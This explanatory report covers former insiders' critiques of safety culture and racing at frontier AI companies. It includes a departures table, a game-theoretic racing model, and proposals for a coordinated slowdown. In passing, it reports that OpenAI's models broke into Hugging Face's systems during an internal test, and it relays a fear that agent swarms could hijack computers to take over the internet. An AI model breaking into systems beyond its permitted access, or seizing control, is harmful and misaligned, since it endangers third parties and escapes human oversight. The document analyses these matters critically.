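# Former insiders' critiques of safety culture and racing at AI companies

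## The companies, their safety teams and the people who left

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all frontier developers. Since 2020, researchers and managers have left OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and then publicly criticised how the industry weighs safety against speed. Some resigned, while others lost their jobs and dispute the reason. In 2024 nearly all of the criticism concerned OpenAI. By 2026 it also concerned Anthropic, which OpenAI employees founded because they were worried about safety, as Goldman recounted in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024).

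Much of the criticism concerns safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether safety comes first when it conflicts with speed or money. Investigators in the nuclear industry coined the phrase after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Written rules are only part of a safety culture. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety rules before he resigned in 2026, but he still urged people to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

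Other critics blame race dynamics, in which each developer cuts caution because it expects rivals to move ahead if it does not. New managers could repair a bad culture inside one company, but they would still face pressure from the race. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, objected mainly to the race. He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks) without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his remarks to the Wall Street Journal.

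### From training to release

The critics are not all safety staff, and some of them built the capabilities they now worry about. Coxon worked on pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing and code. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but behaves erratically. Staff then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and so makes them more likely. Shaya Zarkesh, another Anthropic employee who left in 2026, started on reinforcement learning for models that operate a computer.

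Testing comes next, though it overlaps with training. Each developer has a published safety framework that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version of OpenAI's framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Testers try to make the model do dangerous things in these areas. If it can, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, or hold the model back. At OpenAI, this process goes through a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group. In 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" of safety under this group.

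The developer then releases the model, publishes a safety report called a system card, and keeps working on safeguards. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear.

The danger starts before release, however. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, as Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports. A system card describes such tests after they have been run, so it cannot protect anyone from an accident during them.

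Four kinds of team share the safety work, and their names change often.

- **Alignment** teams do research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which it set up in 2023, worked on this problem for systems much smarter than people.
- **Safety-testing** teams measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of "tracking, evaluating, forecasting, and helping protect against catastrophic risks", in the words that NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes.
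- **Security** teams stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. They also have to keep the models themselves from getting out of their test environments.
- **Policy** teams deal with governments and study how companies and society should prepare. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, worked in this area; PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* covers his exit and that of his colleague Rosie Campbell, who gave the closure of their team as one of her reasons for leaving.

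OpenAI has reorganised these teams repeatedly. It closed Superalignment in 2024 and later spread the Preparedness work across several groups. In February 2026 it dissolved its seven-person "mission alignment" team, as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* noted, citing the newsletter Platformer. Closing a team is weak evidence by itself that safety work has shrunk. OpenAI said in 2024 that the work would continue elsewhere in the company, which could be checked only from the number of people and the computing power assigned to it.

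### Who owns the companies, and why staff own part of them

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, in contrast to Google's for-profit lab, and later reorganised it so it could raise tens of billions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Since October 2025 the operating business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors and held about a quarter of the shares after the 2025 reorganisation.

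Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing reportedly puts its staff at around 5,300, up from roughly 1,000 in November 2024, according to Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*.

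Google, part of the listed company Alphabet, wholly owns Google DeepMind. It bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain research group in 2023. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its parent company is now SpaceX, his rocket business. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that SpaceX is a co-defendant in a former engineer's lawsuit.

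Employees at the younger companies take much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or share-like units. Start-ups pay this way because they are short of cash in their early years and because equity keeps people from leaving. An award typically vests over about four years, which means the employee earns it in instalments and forfeits any unearned part on departure. When a company's valuation climbs as fast as those of the AI developers have, vested equity can be worth far more than years of salary. It is also hard to sell, because until a company lists on a stock exchange, holders usually need its permission or a sale that it organises.

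Critics' financial interests matter in judging their criticism. Someone who attacks a company while holding its shares risks lowering the value of their own holding. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up his equity to be free to criticise the company. A critic who joins a competitor, as OpenAI's former head of alignment Jan Leike did when he went to Anthropic, has a financial interest in criticising their former employer.

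### Departures and dismissals, 2020 to 2026

The table lists the main cases in order of exit. Where only the month is public, it gives the month.

| Name | Company | Role | Left | Form of statement | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Co-lead, Ethical AI team | December 2020 | Posts on Twitter | Google fired her over a critical research paper |
| Dario Amodei and other Anthropic founders | OpenAI | Vice-president of research (Amodei) | From December 2020 | Later interviews | Safety needed more weight than OpenAI gave it |
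| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Vice-president and engineering fellow | May 2023 | Newspaper interview | He wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI | Board member | November 2023 | Joint statement, later interviews | Chief executive Sam Altman withheld information from the board |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | Superalignment researcher | February 2024 | Podcast, July 2024 | OpenAI was more like the Titanic than Apollo |
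| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Superalignment researcher | April 2024 (dismissed) | Podcast, June 2024 | OpenAI guarded its secrets poorly against foreign spies |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Online posts | He doubted OpenAI would act responsibly around AGI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of alignment | May 16, 2024 | Thread on X, May 17 | Safety took "a backseat to shiny products" |
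| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Senior adviser, AGI readiness | October 2024 | Essay on Substack | He could be more effective outside OpenAI |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Safety researcher | November 2024 | Posts on X, January 2025 | The race to AGI is a risky gamble |
| Devin Kim | xAI | Engineer | September 2025 (dismissed) | Lawsuit, June 2026 | xAI fired him for raising safety concerns |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of Safeguards Research | February 9, 2026 | Letter on X | Letting values govern actions is hard |
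| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Research scientist | February 2026 | New York Times essay, February 11 | Advertising will tempt OpenAI to override its rules |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Research infrastructure team lead | About late August 2026 | Essay, November 26 | Anthropic has significantly accelerated the AI race |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining researcher | September 8, 2026 | Thread on X | OpenAI and Anthropic are "gambling with our lives" |
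| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | Safety and alignment researchers | Week of September 28, 2026 (dismissed) | Posts and open letter, October 8 | OpenAI fired them on a pretext |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Oversaw safety reports for 12 launches | By October 3, 2026 | Essay in The Atlantic, October 3 | "The time for trial and error is over" |

Nairametrics, a Nigerian outlet, dates Coxon's thread to September 9, while the account relayed by Reporter.gr dates his remarks to Tuesday, September 8. Time zones probably explain the difference. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) was published at 07:33 Greenwich time on September 9, which was 00:33 in San Francisco, so he almost certainly resigned on September 8, California time. Leike's last day was May 16, 2024, based on his May 17 post saying "yesterday was my last day",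 which is reproduced in *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (Silicon UK, 2024).

The exact dates of the three OpenAI dismissals are not public. Korbak wrote on October 8 that he was dismissed "last week". ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* places all three a few days before Robinson's essay, published on Saturday, October 3. Zarkesh (2026) gave an even rougher date for quitting, writing in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on November 26 that it was "about three months ago".

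The complaints in the table's seventeen entries vary, and some details are disputed. Google has always maintained that it accepted Gebru's resignation and did not fire her. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies the field, said when he left that Google had acted responsibly. He is listed because he wanted to speak freely, and was hardly a critic of his employer. The table includes only people who left and then chose to talk, so it is not a sample of staff opinion. Zarkesh remarks that few people leave Anthropic, and three names from a workforce of thousands cannot show what the rest think. Given what the others would risk by speaking, their silence does not show that they approve.

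### What each kind of source can establish

A resignation post gives a first-hand account soon after the events. Leike's thread shows what he thought in May 2024 and that he was willing to say it under his own name, but some of its claims are stronger evidence than others. He wrote that his team was "struggling for compute" (computing power). Because he ran the team and a record of allocations could prove him wrong, this is better evidence than his broader verdict about shiny products. Podcast remarks vary in the same way. Saunders's comparison of OpenAI with the Titanic, which Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left* quotes at length, conveys how he saw the company's priorities, but it is a metaphor and can't be checked.

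Essays leave room for details, and an editor has at least read any that a newspaper or magazine prints. They are easier to assess when the writer names decisions that others can look up. Among other decisions, Zarkesh names Anthropic's removal of a commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, which anyone can check by comparing the two versions of the policy. Zarkesh also claims that Anthropic's existence may have left the world worse off, but that is a judgment and can't be settled by consulting documents.

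An open letter shows that several people were willing to sign the same text. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which is an argument about incentives and not a report of an event. The October 2026 letter from the three dismissed researchers consists largely of recommendations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations but rejected the researchers' account of why they lost their jobs.

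Sworn testimony carries more weight because a witness who lies can face prosecution and because someone else asks the questions. Saunders and Toner both testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. But much of what insiders tell legislators is prediction, which can be wrong even when the witness is honest.

Kim claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His complaint contains only one side's allegations, though it commits him to an account he must defend. The lawsuit may produce stronger evidence later, if the court orders both sides to hand over documents.

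Anonymous remarks to reporters are the hardest to weigh because readers cannot judge what the speaker saw or wanted. Confirmation can make them more credible. In May 2024, an unnamed person told CNBC that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team, and OpenAI itself told Bloomberg much the same. The first report on the October 2026 dismissals matched the company's account less closely. People "familiar with the matter" told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI then said that the misconduct went further, but it did not explain how.

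In its October 9 reply, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints at length, OpenAI cites a "thorough investigation" and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but doesn't say what the researchers did. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, Korbak says he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator he dealt with as part of his job. He says he believes he was really fired for warning about monitorability, which is how far people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Outsiders can't verify either explanation from the public record.

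### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention, but his letter contains very little that anyone could check. He led the company's Safeguards Research team. On February 9, 2026, he posted on X a two-page letter, with footnotes, that he had shared with colleagues. In it he warned that "the world is in peril" from a set of "interconnected crises" that go beyond AI. He came closest to criticizing his employer when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

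He named no model, launch, skipped test or overruled objection, and he wrote that he had also seen the difficulty in himself and in society at large. The letter is decent evidence that the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams felt a strain between the company's stated values and its daily work. It does not show whether the pressure came from deadlines, revenue or arguments over research priorities.

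News coverage tended to supply reasons that Sharma had not given. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says he "didn't specify why he was leaving" but still counts him in a wave of staff alarmed at companies moving too fast to make money. Tech Brew grouped him with Hitzig, who gave a specific reason, the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT, and with two xAI co-founders whose farewells sounded amicable. Sharma may have had good reasons for saying so little: a duty of confidentiality, loyalty to colleagues, or the fact that Anthropic was only part of what troubled him.

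## Why companies that fear the technology keep building it

Many of the people who build frontier AI think that it could kill a great many others, and they go on building it. The reasoning that leads them there has four steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any single company decides.
2. How dangerous it is will depend on how carefully its builders work.
3. A careful developer near the front can do more good than one that stays out, because it can study the newest models, set an example for competitors and speak to governments with authority.
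4. To keep that influence it has to keep up, which means training ever more capable models and finding the money for them.

Most of the former insiders agree that careful builders are better than careless ones. But they object to the need to keep up with competitors, because each company that keeps up gives the others a reason to go faster.

### Anthropic's founding argument

According to Global News, Dario Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and pledged to make safety more central to their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces the decision to a belief he had formed years earlier, that the people who build AI and the societies that govern it can make its risks larger or smaller. If so, a company that built carefully might reduce the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own.

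Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Competitors can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices to hire the same people. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

He rejects the common reading of the phrase, in which Anthropic rushes to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes "a real tension" in the plan, because a company in the lead has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully. The AI blogger Zvi seized on that footnote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The footnote does weaken the case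 for leading, since Anthropic has less reason to fight for first place if it can improve its competitors' habits from second.

Others think Anthropic's conduct reveals a different plan. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) describes it as a race to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, followed by a pause in which the company uses up its lead doing alignment research. The lead would have to be long enough for that research to be useful, and CA23 expects it to be less than a month. The essay also argues in Anthropic's favour that commercial success helps it influence policy and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It is hard to be more certain about the effect on competitors, because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic.

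Anthropic also applies the argument to countries. In a paper about two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies "must lead" in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power. Amodei gives the same reason for rejecting a pause. According to Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said outright in his January 2026 essay that others would go ahead regardless. Zvi read this as a commitment to racing. The claim is somewhat circular, because the people best placed to build powerful AI all believe that somebody else will, and the belief stays true as long as they act on it.

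### Google in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025

Geoffrey Hinton described how competition made Google less cautious. When he left the company in May 2023, he told the New York Times that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology and had held back systems that might do harm. Then Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, which threatened Google's main business, and Google hurried to release one as well.

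The dates support Hinton's account. Google had kept its conversational model LaMDA largely to itself since 2021. It announced a public chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and one day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Bard opened to users in March. Hinton still thought Google had behaved responsibly, so in his account decent managers sped up because a competitor did. He was unusually frank about applying the "somebody will build it" argument to his own career too, saying he consoled himself with "the normal excuse".

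In January 2025, two months after he left OpenAI, Steven Adler wrote on X that the industry was stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing course alone. Adler argued that even if a lab sincerely wanted to develop AGI responsibly, its rivals could cut corners to catch up, and that this pushed all of them to speed up.

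Adler did not accuse OpenAI of skipping any particular test. But on the day he posted, as the industry reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Altman's statement is direct evidence for the part of Adler's claim about speed, but it doesn't show whether anyone cut corners to meet the earlier dates.

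### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had modeled Adler's equilibrium mathematically more than a decade earlier. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

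The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is how much the teams dislike losing to one another. The value of e ranges from 0, where teams do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad to them as a disaster.

In the no-information case, a team chooses its safety level without knowing anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all the other teams choose s and one team considers trimming its safety to s − d. If p(d) is its chance of winning, its expected score is

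p(d) × (s − d) + (1 − p(d)) × s(1 − e),

which rearranges to

s(1 − e) + p(d) × (se − d).

Without any trimming, the teams have equal chances, so p(0) = 1/n. Trimming by a small amount d works like having d more capability, and it raises the team's chance of winning by about d/μ. The benefit is that extra chance multiplied by se, or sed/μ. The cost is d/n, the safety the team gives up in the races it would have won anyway. Benefit and cost balance when se/μ = 1/n. Since safety cannot go above 1, the symmetric equilibrium is

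s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

Larger departures do not pay either. At this level of safety, a team lowers its expected score by trimming any amount, and also by adding any amount. With μ = 1 the formula gives these results:

| Teams (n) | Dislike of a rival's win (e) | Safety each team chooses (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

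More teams and greater dislike between them both make the race more dangerous. Two teams that only mildly mind losing to each other choose full safety, while two that dread it accept an even chance of disaster. A larger μ reduces the danger because luck and skill then matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

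On these assumptions, founding Anthropic was a mistake because it added a team. But the model also assumes that every team has the same preferences and that none can change what another wants. Anthropic's founders were betting that a careful team would behave differently from the rest and would improve the others' behaviour. The model can't be used to test that bet, but it does show that the case for founding the company depended heavily on it.

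Several other assumptions fail for real companies. The model assumes that the race ends with a single win, but developers release new AI systems every few months and can correct some mistakes between releases. It also assumes that teams cannot make agreements and that no government can stop them. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when OpenAI had not won the race. Real companies also know a good deal about one another from published test scores and from hiring one another's staff.

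Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between safety and speed, because more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. The race would be much less worrying if models always did so. But when more powerful models fail to follow those intentions, the consequences can be more severe.

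### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon worked on how to train models for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". OpenAI's staff, he said, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes well and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no other company would act as responsibly as theirs.

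If Coxon is right about OpenAI, better-informed staff or more serious leaders might help. His account of Anthropic is more troubling because understanding the danger is part of the problem there. The more dangerous people think the technology is, the more it matters to them that nobody careless gets it first. That explains why he did not ask Anthropic to try harder and instead named government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, which both act on all the companies at once.

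His remark about OpenAI is too sweeping. It is an impression of what thousands of people take seriously, and senior OpenAI researchers had signed a public letter in July asking for ways to slow the field down. His remarks about the race were better supported. In the same week, according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the most capable one it had released.

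Kim writes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views and that he left before his stock options vested. Zvi reported in November, in *AI #195*, that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, so he must have kept some from somewhere. Either way, he was not speaking well of Anthropic to protect a holding in it, and he criticized his previous employer.

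This resignation stood out because of how people still working at Anthropic responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was not clearly on track to get one.

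Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In his view, nobody can yet reliably align such systems, and existing techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

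Both men were criticising their own employer's position while working there, so they are believable about what they think. Their replies confirm Coxon's claims that people at Anthropic take extinction seriously and that fear of competitors helps to keep them building the technology. Hubinger's admission also exposes a gap in the racing model, which assumes that a team can make its system as safe as it likes if it accepts the delay. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, a company could win the race by a wide margin and still have no safe option.

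The replies do not show how widely Anthropic's staff share these views. A staff survey could test Marks's claim about seniority. Nolan compares Hubinger's number with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that loss of control over AI would end in extinction or something as severe. The survey question had no deadline, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, so the two estimates are further apart than they look.

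Besides the fear of competitors, Marks cited commercial pressure, which appears in the four-step argument only as a means to an end. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. An employee who believes the world needs Anthropic to stay ahead, and who will also become rich if it does, cannot easily tell which reason motivates them.

### Shaya Zarkesh on distrusting competitors

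Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's belief that it should stay ahead distorts its judgment. In the letter to former colleagues, last updated on December 1, Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that it hires altruistic people, but traces the problem to that altruism. People who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so "it becomes easier to justify compromising on safety principles". Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

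According to the letter, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually its people came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Zarkesh also points to zero data retention, an arrangement under which a developer keeps no record of what a business customer types or receives. Such records help a developer spot misuse after it happens. Anthropic had decided to drop the arrangement but, Zarkesh says, recently reversed that decision under competitive pressure.

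Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones (a technique called distillation). The letter gives no measurements of these effects. OpenAI and Google had plenty of their own reasons to hurry, and it is hard to say how much slower they would have gone without Anthropic.

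Anthropic justifies its work at the frontier by saying that it does not trust others to lead. Zarkesh argues in the letter that this gives the company an institutional incentive to keep thinking badly of them. The more charitable its people become about OpenAI and Altman, the harder it is for them to defend their own acceleration. In the racing model, this gives Anthropic a reason to keep e high, and a high e makes the race dangerous. Zarkesh says the same thing happens to individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to suspect that their work does harm, and Zarkesh did not notice the full extent of this "motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

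A low opinion of a competitor can also be accurate. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but finds its current models "obviously" less misaligned than OpenAI's. If that is right, Anthropic's staff have some grounds for preferring their own company, even if they also have an incentive to prefer it.

Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's decision in November to publish figures showing how the perplexity of its models had improved over time. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Zarkesh calls the release "a true olive branch". Labs normally guard these figures closely, and OpenAI published them without any assurance that others would follow.

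The letter is fair about the drawbacks. OpenAI may favor a limit based on perplexity because it would benefit the company. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, since it doesn't account for later training or safety filters. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will always find a reasonable objection to whichever measure is proposed, and that even its own people will be unable to separate the objection from their competitive interest. Anthropic can prove this prediction wrong by publishing its own figures or agreeing to some other common measure.

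Zarkesh also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Those decisions suggest that companies don't always put keeping up with competitors first.

### The promise to pause alone

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore lets the company continue when the race is close, which is when a promise to pause is most needed.

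Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with Time, saying that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The racing model allows a rough check of this claim. If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 each choose safety of 0.5, and one of them alone then switches to full safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. Kaplan's claim is therefore a little too strong, because one team's caution does help somewhat, but few companies would accept such a large drop in their chance of winning.

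The promise had value beyond its direct effect because outsiders could hold Anthropic to it. Amodei now writes that if he and his colleagues ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out if it can't. Anthropic has since slowed down by choice, putting off a training run in November. But it can reverse such a choice whenever it likes, and outsiders could not say it had broken its word.

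### Calls to slow down together

If no company can risk slowing down alone, the obvious answer is for them to slow down together, and in 2026 many insiders asked for that. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked for tools that could deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. The signatories are a minority of the industry (Anthropic's staff alone outnumber them about four to one), and asking for the ability to slow down is a weaker position than asking for a slowdown now. Still, they are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than the handful of insiders who left, because there are more of them and they kept their jobs.

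Amodei took up the phrase in September, a few days after Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

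He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside the company with nearly the same access as staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and left the other two steps to negotiation.

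Amodei argues that a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for one, would have taught researchers little about the dangers of strong models because the models of that time were too weak. Studying them for that purpose would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

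Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives feed a race to the bottom, but he did not trust Anthropic as the messenger. He pointed out that it was winning that race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. The company in the lead has an interest in everyone slowing down at once. Nevertheless, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. That would be surprising if the plan served only Anthropic, though endorsing an essay commits them to little.

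The same column raises the more practical difficulty of verifying a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei compares such a limit to the arms-control treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei therefore puts a lot of weight on evaluators who work inside the companies, but nobody has yet arranged for them to work inside Chinese ones.

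On China, the column draws on a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The players may both pause or both race, depending on the size of the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubts about whether the prize exists. Sometimes both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In a case called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. Amodei would counter that danger by keeping advanced chips out of China. In the model, though, the laggard stops rushing only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, which would be a reason to tell Beijing more about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

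Some people in the industry don't accept that there is a problem to coordinate on. Zvi's *AI #188* summarises a podcast interview in which Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips in the race, treats safety and alignment as engineering problems that the labs will solve like any others. Huang comes from an industry where a chip has to work every time, and Zvi noticed that he became cautious when asked to suppose that the labs could not solve these problems. His disagreement with Hubinger and Marks is therefore largely a factual one about whether anyone has methods that will work on much more capable systems. Hubinger and Marks, who work on such methods for a living, say that nobody has them yet.

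Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, ETV Bharat reported, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can judge for itself when to wait. Meta's delay shows that a company can put caution before a launch date, but it does not address Adler's argument about what happens when competitors use that time to catch up.

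Others think pacing is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that after Amodei published his second essay, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", which he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed in a bill. Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks it can be built safely. If every country joined a pause, only the first reason would no longer apply. Zvi has asked him to say plainly whether he would want a pause in that case.

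### What the companies had agreed by December 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and Altman each published another essay. Amodei outlined a five-part law. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, submit to tests that could lead the government to block a model, and host embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and meet set safety thresholds before increasing capabilities further.

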